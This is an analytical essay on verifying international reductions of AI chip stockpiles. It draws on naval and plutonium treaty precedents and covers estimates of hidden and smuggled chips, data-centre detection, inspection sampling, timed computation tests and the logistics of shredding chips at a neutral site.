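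The worst quarrel over quality concerned the *Mutsu*, Japan's newest battleship, which Hughes wanted Japan to scrap. Japan refused and gave up the older *Settsu* instead, which left it with the same number of ships and less than 2,000 extra tons. But according to the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes said the difference in efficiency was considerable because Japan would now have two ships of the latest design. To restore the balance, the United States completed two new battleships and scrapped two old ones, and Britain got permission to build two while scrapping four. After these changes, the Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* put the total for scrapping at 68 ships and nearly 1.9 million tons.

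The navies measured tonnage differently, so a new British ship of 35,000 tons by British measurement came to 37,000 by American measurement. In December 1921 the Press Association reported that Britain would keep 20 ships totalling 582,050 tons, while HMSO's text of the treaty gives 558,950 tons for what appear to be the same ships, probably because it uses British measurements. The treaty solved this for future ships by defining a standard displacement, which included the crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Ships already in service kept their national ratings.

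The Press Association reported that the negotiators also took age into account, letting Britain keep more tonnage than the United States because many British ships were older. A conversion table for chips could include a similar allowance, so that an old chip counted for less than a new chip of the same speed.

StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* points out that many of the scrapped ships were obsolete, and of the fifteen older American ships that had to go at once, thirteen were at least 15 years old. But the treaty also condemned thirteen unfinished American ships that would have been among the most powerful in the world. The treaty listed the ships by name, so the admirals could not choose which ones to give up. A chip agreement could name models and quantities in the same way.

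The treaty's ratio was also fairly close to the existing balance, and Hughes defended it on that basis. The same principle applied to AI chips would preserve a ratio of around 10 to 1. To reach 5 to 3, A would have to give up more than 8 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents, even if B gave up none.

When France ratified the Washington Naval Treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and could not extend to other types of ship. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but not their total tonnage, and the navies began to compete in building the largest cruisers it allowed. Japan designed an aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to displace less than the 10,000 tons at which the treaty began to count a ship as a carrier. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits, and relations between Britain and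 the United States reached a low point, according to Hall (1982), a history of the later naval negotiations. If a chip agreement counted only 8-bit operations, chip designers would have a similar reason to work on memory, faster links and other number formats.

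## What an exchange proves when stockpiles are unknown

After a round of exchanges at the neutral site, inspectors know exactly how much computing power each country has given up, but not how much it has left. If the United States and China each surrender 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors can't tell from the surrendered chips whether China's stockpile fell from 2 million to 1.5 million or from 3 million to 2.5 million.

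The inspectors can be sure that each country has 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents than it would otherwise have had, and that the exchange hasn't changed the gap between the two stockpiles, even if some chips are hidden. If China secretly had 300,000 more than the United States believed, the American lead was 300,000 smaller than the Americans thought, both before and after the exchange. The ratio between the stockpiles does change, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing the totals.

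A country that hands over 500,000 H100-equivalents must also have had at least that many at the start. But the exchange doesn't show how many it kept, so an exchange alone can't establish that a country is below a ceiling. To show that China had no more than 1 million H100-equivalents left, inspectors would need evidence about the chips it didn't hand over.

### A precedent in plutonium

The United States and Russia once agreed to equal cuts of this kind in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which they signed in 2000 and amended in 2010. Each country would eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium that it no longer needed for defence, according to *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. American officials estimated that this was enough for about 17,000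 nuclear weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With US* (2025).

The two governments promised to eliminate a fixed amount of plutonium, so neither had to find out the size of the other's stockpile first. For the same reason, carrying out the promise would not have shown how much plutonium either country had left.

Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. IPFM attributes this largely to a dispute over the United States changing its disposal method without Russia's consent. The United States planned to scrap a half-built plant in South Carolina that would have turned the plutonium into reactor fuel. The Kremlin also blamed worsening relations, including American sanctions and what it called interference in Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US* (2016). On 27 October 2025, President Putin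 signed the law that formally ended Russia's participation, according to a translation in IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025).

The agreement was probably never legally in force. Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) says it took effect in 2011, but IPFM says it never did, because Russia's ratification law was due to take effect ten days after its official publication and Russia never published it. IPFM's account also explains why the 2025 law cancels the agreement itself and doesn't mention the ratification.

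When Russia suspended the agreement, it promised not to use its 34 tonnes for any military purpose. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a research website, argues that this promise still holds, while IPFM thinks it probably does but calls its legal status unclear. The precedent is therefore useful mainly for its terms, which show that two rivals can agree on equal amounts without a ceiling on what each keeps. The quarrels that ended the deal were about disposal and wider politics. But sixteen years after signing, the United States hadn't finished its disposal plant. If two countries shredded chips in rounds, they would have destroyed some of them even if the deal later collapsed.

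### The hidden-chip formula

Uncertainty about the totals matters much more when countries want to cut their stockpiles to a particular level. Suppose the other side has counted C of a country's chips, while another H are hidden. The country agrees to give up a fraction q of its stockpile. It surrenders that fraction of the counted chips, so it has

(1 − q)C + H

left. The target was (1 − q)C, so the country exceeds it by a fraction

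H / ((1 − q)C).

A deeper cut lowers the target but doesn't change the number of hidden chips, so that number becomes larger relative to the target. The table shows the effect when hidden chips equal 5% of the counted ones.

| Cut | Target, as a share of C | Really left, as a share of C | Excess over the target | Hidden share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 5.6% | 5% |
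| 50% | 50% | 55% | 10% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 500% | 83% |

Negotiators can also use the formula to work out how accurate their count must be. If they accept an excess of 10%, the hidden chips can equal at most 5% of the counted chips for a 50% cut, 1% for a 90% cut and 0.1% for a 99% cut. For a Chinese stockpile of 2 million H100-equivalents, those limits are 100,000, 20,000 and 2,000. For an American stockpile of 12 million, they are six times as large, so the United States would have to look for much smaller quantities of hidden chips in China than China would in the United States.

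An estimate of a rival's stockpile can also be too high. Suppose the United States thinks China has 2 million H100-equivalents and demands 90% of them, but China has only 1.9 million. Surrendering 1.8 million would leave China with 100,000, half of what both sides intended it to keep. China would object that it had fewer chips than the United States thought, but it would make the same objection if it had 2 million and had hidden 100,000 of them.

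### Could governments count to within 5%?

Participants in the discussion under Greenblatt's proposal disagree about how accurately rival states could estimate each other's chip stockpiles. The optimistic view is that each side's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's total to within 5% fairly easily, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. On this view, countries probably won't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist, and governments could improve the estimates by showing each other what they have.

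A commenter replied that this was plausible but hard to be confident about. Citing a chart in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the commenter said that estimates of Huawei's 2025 production by Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, differed by 50%. The commenter doubted that either country's intelligence services would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American production records, since American chip companies would have written them. The example of a 90% cut that leaves 50% too much comes from the same reply.

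The 5% is for a country's whole stockpile, while the 50% is for one company's output in one year. But Huawei accounts for a large part of the Chinese total. Suppose one analyst estimates its 2025 chips at 400,000 H100-equivalents and another at 600,000. A negotiator who took the midpoint could be wrong by 100,000, which for a stockpile of 2 million is the entire 5% margin of error.

Other published figures for Huawei in 2025 are even further apart. Kessler, an American official, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips (Wccftech, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentions a reported target of 400,000. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000.

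The estimates differ partly because the low one counts only what China could make by itself. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to get the main silicon for its chips from TSMC in Taiwan, despite US export controls. Analysts who included this silicon projected 700,000 chips or more. An inspector who counted only the output of Chinese factories would have missed the silicon from TSMC.

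An inspector could also overestimate Huawei's output by looking only at manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, used all of its advanced production lines for Ascend chips, it could make silicon for tens of millions a year. But each finished chip also needs memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI therefore uses memory supply to estimate Huawei's 2026 output, and arrives at 1.5 million chips. Only about 240,000 of them would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 would use old stocks and smuggled memory, and 750,000 would use a slower type. A good count of Chinese chips thus depends on knowing how many foreign parts Huawei has stockpiled.

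Intelligence agencies may know more than these public estimates show, but Kessler was presenting the American government's own assessment, and it was a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. Even if the government deliberately counted only domestic capacity, a negotiator who used its number to estimate China's stockpile would have badly underestimated it.

### Counting from records

Most estimates of how many chips exist start with financial data. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI chips, estimates how much came from each model, and divides by that model's price. It can then compare the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. This method works well for a listed company that has to publish its accounts, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

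Even careful counts contain errors large enough to matter here. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5% of its world total, after finding that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from a category of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has nevertheless traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Finding the chips is much harder than finding their owners. Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's AI chips in its survey of large data centres, which didn't look for small ones.

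The most detailed public breakdown of China's computing power is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up what Chinese companies get from four sources.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
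| Chips rented in other countries | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the figure implied by Epoch AI's customs data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. A colleague independently estimated China's compute from what its companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same total of 2.8 million. Still, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude.

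Legal purchases are the easiest part to count, since the sellers publish their sales, and rented chips are the hardest. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer. Under a treaty, however, rented chips would be difficult to hide from the United States because the government could require American companies to report them. The estimate also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so a country could have fewer working chips than its purchase records suggest without hiding any.

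### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Smuggled chips are a particular problem for an exchange because the smugglers tried to avoid leaving records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips in every publicly alleged case of diversion from legal buyers and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of these. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts haven't yet ruled on most of the allegations,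 and some of the chips may not have reached China. After adjusting for this and for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI got a median estimate of about 530,000.

The other method uses reporting from inside China by journalists who have interviewed dealers and seen their contracts. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, and got about 700,000 chips. The two results overlap, which is some evidence that neither is far off. But the diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI guesses is between 10% and 80%.

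One discovery can considerably change an estimate of how many chips have been smuggled. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 but thought the real number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Trade statistics offer another check, because the importing and exporting countries record the same shipment separately. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method could find shipments that no prosecutor knows about, but only if at least one customs office records them.

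These ranges greatly affect how many chips remain after an exchange. Suppose American negotiators put China's stockpile at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including 660,000 smuggled ones, and the two countries agree to halve their stockpiles. China surrenders 900,000, which should leave it with 900,000. If smugglers had really brought in 1.6 million, China would have 1.84 million left, slightly more than the Americans thought it had before the exchange. If they had brought in 290,000, China would have only 530,000 left. Both smuggling figures are extreme but within Epoch AI's 90% range.

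### Looking for data centres

If records are inadequate, a government can look for the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Large facilities are easier to detect than small ones, mainly because of their cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the facility looks odd in a satellite image. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

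The figure of 10,000 comes largely from one test, in which a computer program looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That is a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some far larger than 10 megawatts. The consumption of a 100-kilowatt data centre, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, looks like that of many ordinary businesses with refrigerators. A government would also need the rival's power companies to hand over their records, and the rival could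 keep a data centre out of those records by generating its own power at the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can fully rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country that actively hides its chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of underground cooling equipment, but only if someone has placed them nearby. As a very rough upper limit, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips worldwide might have no traceable owner.

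These sizes are a problem for deep cuts. A single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 5% of a Chinese stockpile of 2 million. After a 90% cut, China could exceed its target of 200,000 by 10% with 20 sites of 1,000 each, and each site would look like an ordinary building with a large air conditioner.

Chips that aren't running would be even harder to find. A country could store them in crates in a warehouse, where they would need no cooling and hardly any electricity. They would be useless until installed, but a government that mainly wanted a reserve in case the agreement collapsed might accept that. Satellite images and electricity records would then be almost no help in finding them, and the other side would have to rely on sales records, informants and spies.

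### Declarations and inspections

Governments can reduce the uncertainty by declaring what they have and letting inspectors check. Nuclear treaties have used this method for decades, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the mixed results. Countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install cameras.

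The early version of this system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments then gave inspectors much more power to investigate suspicious sites, which they usually do after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker finds no known major failures of the strongest systems, including those that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, used to check each other's missiles. That is encouraging, although successful violations may have gone undetected.

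A declaration would help a chip agreement even if nobody trusted it. Once a country has listed every chip by serial number, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires, any unlisted chip that turns up is evidence of a violation. Inspectors wouldn't need to know the true total to prove that the country had lied. Without a list, the country could say it never claimed to have shown them everything. Inspectors can also compare the declared total with sales records and ask about any difference.

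If a government declares only its total compute, the figure could fit very different chip counts, and inspectors would have no list of sites to visit. For example, a reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this would equal about 1.6 million H100s if China counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it counted 8-bit ones.

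Governments would have to reveal the location of their data centres, which might be sensitive. Baker thinks this obstacle is manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. He expects AI treaties to be no harder to verify than nuclear treaties were, provided that countries prepare well in advance. However, his argument concerns rules enforced through mechanisms on the chips themselves, and a country could have hidden its older chips long before any such system existed.

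### What repeated rounds could reveal

Each round of exchange raises the minimum number of chips that each side is known to have had. If the United States believed that China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents and China has surrendered 1.9 million, the estimate was too low, unless factories made some of those chips after the deal began. However many chips China surrenders, though, the total can't show that the estimate was too high.

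The surrendered chips would also provide information. Nvidia could compare the serial numbers on its chips with its sales records to find out which customers' chips had ended up in China. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was building from the serial numbers on captured ones, and inspectors could try the same with Ascend chips if Huawei numbers them in order. But the Allies captured tanks more or less at random, whereas China would choose which chips to hand over and would probably keep back any whose origin was embarrassing.

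A government could also watch what happens to its rival's AI industry. If the rival had surrendered most of its supposed stockpile, its companies should have to ration their services, cancel training runs or pay much more to rent chips. If none of this happened, the rival might have had more chips than it admitted, or it might have found ways to use fewer chips or rented some abroad.

One side may eventually refuse another round, and it will be difficult to tell why. That side may be running out of chips, or it may have plenty but want to keep them, suspect the other side of cheating, or have companies that refuse to give up any more. One-for-one terms also give the side with fewer chips a good reason to stop early.

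Agreeing to another round is ambiguous too. Suppose an honest country has 1 million H100-equivalents, while a cheat has shown the other side 1 million and hidden another 500,000. Each surrenders 250,000 per round. After three rounds, the honest country has 250,000 left and may well refuse to give up its last chips. The cheat can complete a fourth round and still have 500,000. Refusing the fourth round is therefore, if anything, slightly better evidence of honesty than agreeing to it, though a clever cheat might refuse for that reason.

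### Small rounds first, deep cuts later

Small early cuts need little knowledge of the other side's total stockpile. If a country has hidden chips equal to 5% of its counted stock, a 10% cut leaves it less than 6% above its target, so two countries could reasonably begin with their current estimates. During these cuts, they could exchange declarations, investigate differences and let inspectors practise. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

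Small cuts have the drawback of leaving nearly all the chips in place. After a 10% cut, China would still have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the United States nearly 11 million, many times what a frontier project uses.

The cuts could eventually go deeper if inspectors could rule out smaller hidden stocks. Suppose again that both sides accept an excess of 10%. If inspectors could rule out a total of more than 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, China could cut its 2 million by 50% and the United States its 12 million by about 92%. If they could lower the limit to 10,000, the cuts could be 95% and about 99%. The estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that inspectors can't yet be sure of even the 100,000 limit against a determined cheat, especially one that spreads its chips over many small sites.

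## Testing and destroying chips at a neutral site

The other side has to be sure about the chips a country hands over, however many it has hidden. Inspectors at the neutral site need to establish that each item is the chip on the sender's list, has the computing power the agreement credits it with, has not been counted before, and cannot be used again. A country could cheat by sending dead chips, relabeling weak chips as strong ones, bringing the same chips back in a later round, or swapping a working chip for scrap between the test bench and the shredder.

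### Checking what a chip is

The simplest check is to compare each serial number with the sender's list and with the numbers from earlier rounds. According to Baker, American and Russian inspectors used serial numbers this way under several nuclear treaties to detect swapped missiles. But putting a new number on an old chip is easy, so this check mostly catches mistakes and careless cheats.

Some chips also have an identity that is harder to copy. Nvidia's H100 contains a private key, a secret number built into the hardware, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's records without learning the key. Harack and colleagues warn that serious questions remain about how secure such keys are, and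 a state that extracted one might be able to put it in another device. The maker also controls the records, so Chinese inspectors would depend on Nvidia's and American inspectors on Huawei's, and a government could order its own company to falsify them.

Inspectors could also track chips with glitter, a low-tech method that Harack and colleagues mention for keeping a chip registry. They glue the glitter onto the chip's casing and photograph the pattern, which is random and very hard to reproduce. The pattern doesn't prove what the chip is, but inspectors can check it against the photograph to confirm that the chip about to be shredded is the one that passed the test earlier.

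Inspectors can also X-ray the chip. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, says that current AI chips can be identified by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory sits in stacks next to the main piece of silicon, so an X-ray should show whether the stacks are there and whether the package is an empty shell. It can't show whether the circuits work, and it would show little difference between Nvidia's H100 and the H20, a slowed-down relative designed for the Chinese market that has only about 15% of the H100's computing power.

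Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to image all of an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem for monitoring how chips are used, because one chip with a secret back door could undermine the whole system. It matters much less when the chips will be destroyed, since a back door in a shredded chip is harmless. Inspectors can also cut open as many chips as they like, because both sides have already agreed to lose them. A laboratory can photograph a chip's top layer, remove it, and repeat with each layer below. Baker and colleagues say that matching these images to the chip's design is an unsolved problem, but inspectors would only need to confirm that the silicon is roughly what the sender says it is.

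### Timing a calculation

The most important test is to run a computation on the chip. Inspectors could have it multiply two matrices of random whole numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, which takes about 9 × 10¹² operations. At its theoretical speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 would finish in about 4 milliseconds, while an H20 would need about 30. Real chips fall short of their theoretical speed, so inspectors would first time some chips that both sides accept as genuine. They would also repeat the multiplication for several minutes, because a damaged chip may work at first and then fail or slow down as it heats up.

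Checking the answer takes much less computation than producing it. Suppose the chip multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. The inspector picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty such checks. Each check takes about 5,000 times less arithmetic than the original multiplication. The inspector could therefore run the checks on an ordinary laptop, without trusting the chip, its maker or the server it sits in.

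This test makes the chip's identity less important. If a counterfeit does an H100's work at an H100's speed, the sender has given up an H100's worth of computing power. The main weakness is that a correct answer doesn't show which chip produced it. A dead chip could pass the test if its server secretly sent the problem to a working chip nearby. The site should cut all outside connections and run every chip in the room at once, so that no chip has time to do another's work. It could also measure electricity use, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

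Memory needs its own test, because a chip can be fast at arithmetic and still have faulty memory. Inspectors could fill an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data, which can't be compressed, and then read it back. A chip with less working memory than declared would have to lose some of the data or fetch it from elsewhere, and inspectors would probably notice the delay. None of these tests would measure how much longer a chip would have lasted, so a sender could hand over its most worn-out chips.

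### How many chips to test

If a fraction f of a delivery is bad and inspectors test n chips at random, the probability that they find at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

As with random checks of a data centre's records, testing 300 randomly chosen chips gives inspectors about a 95% chance of catching a delivery in which 1% of the chips are bad. If only 0.1% are bad, inspectors need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. Baker rearranges the formula behind these figures to work out how many chips inspectors have to examine in data centres.

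| Share that is bad | Bad chips in a delivery of 1 million | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the delivery, so 300 tests cover 3% of 10,000 chips but only 0.03% of a million. Testing therefore costs less per chip in a large delivery, but cheating on 1% of the chips is also worth more.

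A state could try to avoid detection by cheating only slightly in each round. Suppose it puts 10 bad chips into every delivery of 10,000, and inspectors test 300. They have only a 26% chance of catching it in any one round, but about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in ten rounds. By then it would have saved only 100 chips, a small gain for the risk of wrecking the agreement.

All of this assumes that the sample is random. Inspectors should choose the chips after the crates arrive, and neither side should control the choice. The two teams could each write down a secret number, reveal both at the same time, and use the sum to pick the chips from the list. The choice is random as long as at least one team picks its number at random.

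The site may be able to run the timed calculation on every chip instead of a sample. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100s and uses at most about 10 kilowatts. If the site had 100 test stations and each took an hour to unpack, connect and test one server, it could test a million chips in 52 days of continuous work, and the tests would use about a megawatt. Sampling would then be necessary only for slow or destructive tests, such as cutting chips open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly suggests checking a small number of randomly selected chips against their intended design.

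### When a delivery fails

Some chips will fail even if the sender is honest. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often need maintenance or die entirely. Rough handling on the journey could break more. If 1% of the chips in an honest delivery are dead, a sample of 300 will contain about three dead chips. A rule that rejected any delivery with a single failure in the sample would reject about 95% of such deliveries.

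Inspectors could tolerate a few failures, but this makes cheating easier. If they accept up to six failures in a sample of 300 chips, they will reject only about 3% of honest deliveries in which 1% of the chips are dead. But they will have a 95% chance of rejecting a delivery only if at least about 4% of its chips are bad.

Inspectors should treat dead chips and disguised ones differently. A dead chip earns the sender no credit, and the sender replaces it with a working one. If the sample contains many dead chips, inspectors test the whole delivery at the sender's expense. A weak chip with a strong chip's label is more serious, because someone must have relabeled it. Even one should lead to a test of the whole delivery and a formal explanation from the sender, and the site should keep the chip as evidence instead of shredding it. The sender may still be innocent, since a company could have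 unknowingly bought counterfeits from a smuggler.

A sender whose delivery fails also shouldn't be able to take it home, mix in other chips, and try again under the same rules. With 300 tests, a delivery that is 1% false has about a 5% chance of passing. Over fourteen attempts, a cheating sender would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one through. Testing every chip in a resubmitted delivery would remove this loophole.

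### Whose equipment?

Neither side would want to rely on a test machine that its rival had built, because the machine could pass bad chips or steal information from good ones. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. Baker says the host typically supplies some of the inspectors' equipment and examines whatever they bring. The inspectors, in turn, measure objects with known properties to check their instruments for sabotage. At a chip site, these objects would be the genuine chips that inspectors timed in advance.

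Harack and colleagues suggest that the rivals and a credible third party could each supply a monitoring device and raise an alarm if the results disagreed. The site could use test machines in the same way and credit a chip only if all three machines accepted it. Harack and colleagues also suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. In an older precaution, one side brings ten identical machines and the other chooses which to use and which to take apart.

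The test machines also contain chips, and inspectors can't fully check an advanced chip without destroying it. The machines could use simple chips with much larger circuits instead. Harack and colleagues note that people can reliably image such chips, which would be fast enough to generate random numbers, run a clock and check an answer.

The owner's hardware and software are the hardest part to replace. An Ascend chip runs on Huawei's boards with Huawei's drivers, so American inspectors couldn't just plug it into an American server. They would have to use Huawei's equipment and rely on the timed calculation, whose answer they can check themselves. The site could also keep a few Huawei servers that inspectors had examined thoroughly, and move randomly chosen chips into them for a second test.

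### Destroying the chips

A crack through the main piece of silicon will normally ruin a chip. It is harder to make sure that the sender doesn't switch chips after the test and that nobody can salvage the parts. A press next to the test station could punch a hole through each chip while both teams watched, and lorries could take the remains to a shredder later. If ten presses each took 30 seconds per chip, they could punch a million chips in about 35 days.

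The hole should go through the memory as well. An H100 has five working memory stacks, each about a centimetre across, so a shredder that leaves pieces several centimetres wide could leave whole stacks intact. Removing a stack from a broken package and reusing it would be difficult, but a million H100s contain five million stacks, and a government short of memory might try. The US National Security Agency requires shredders for classified solid-state storage to leave particles no larger than 2 millimetres. Shredding AI chips to that size would make both the chips and their memory impossible to reuse.

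Crushing without shredding is less reliable, because the chip's packaging may protect some of the parts. Melting is the most thorough method, because no circuit survives a smelter. Copper smelters already take scrap circuit boards to recover copper and precious metals. But once scrap from many sources is in a furnace, nobody can tell which chips were in it, so inspectors would want to punch or shred the chips first.

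Future chips might be able to destroy themselves. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealed enclosures that could permanently disable a chip by blowing many microscopic fuses if anyone tampered with it. An agreement could use the same mechanism to retire chips. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the fuses had blown, and the memory might remain usable, so the mechanism wouldn't completely replace shredding.

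Baker outlines an inspection at a chip-destruction facility that combines on-site inspectors with unattended surveillance equipment. Both states' teams should also be able to search anything leaving the building, as inspectors did at missile sites. Weighing the chips before and after shredding provides another check. If 10 tonnes of chips go into the shredder and only 9 tonnes of fragments come out, someone has to find the missing tonne before the site issues a certificate.

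### What a million chips would involve

The weight depends mostly on whether owners send whole servers or remove the chips first. A DGX H100 weighs about 130 kilograms, while an H100 on a plug-in card weighs about 1.2 kilograms. The table's assumptions are 20-tonne lorry loads, one shredder running around the clock at 5 tonnes an hour, and a price of $1,000 per tonne. Actual shredders process from less than one tonne an hour to more than ten, and fine shredding is slower.

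| For 1 million H100s | Whole servers | Loose cards |
|---|---|---|
| Items to move | 125,000 | 1 million |
| Weight without packaging | 16,250 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes |
| Lorry loads | about 810 | 60 |
| Shredding time | 135 days | 10 days |
| Shredding cost | $16 million | $1.2 million |

Even the heavier option would fill only a fraction of a large container ship. If the site also needed 500 staff for a year at $200,000 each, staff and shredding would together cost about $116 million, or 0.3% of the $34 billion that a million H100s cost at their launch price. Freight, insurance, buildings and guards would add to this, but the chips themselves would still be the main cost.

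Loose cards are cheaper to transport and let owners keep their processors, power supplies and cabling. However, the site then has to install each card in a test server, which takes longer and could damage the card. Owners would also be left with empty servers ready for new chips. Whole servers arrive ready to test, but they expose the inspectors to more untrusted equipment.

These estimates suggest that a single site could destroy China's entire estimated stockpile of a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, and a matching number from the United States, in well under a year. Testing would take about 200 days with 100 stations, and less with more. If both sides cut by the same proportion instead, the United States could have to destroy many more chips than China. Halving an American stockpile of 12 million would take the same site more than 300 days for the American chips alone, if they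 were all H100s.

### Keeping secrets during inspection

Owners might worry that a rival could recover model weights or customers' data from surrendered chips. The chip's main memory is a small risk because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the memory test would overwrite anything left. Storage drives are a much bigger risk because they keep data without power, and a DGX H100 server has about 30 terabytes of storage, enough for many copies of a large model's weights. Owners should remove or destroy the drives before shipping, and inspectors have no reason to object because drives don't count towards the exchange. Owners would also want to erase any passwords or settings stored on the circuit boards.

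The makers might worry more about reverse engineering. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from companies and governments to any inspection of advanced chip production, because it could reveal the trade secrets that keep firms like TSMC and Nvidia ahead. A finished chip reveals less than a factory, since it shows what the maker built but not all the steps and machine settings used to build it. Nvidia has also sold millions of H100s, and smugglers have taken many of its chips to China, so Chinese engineers can already get one to cut open without a treaty.

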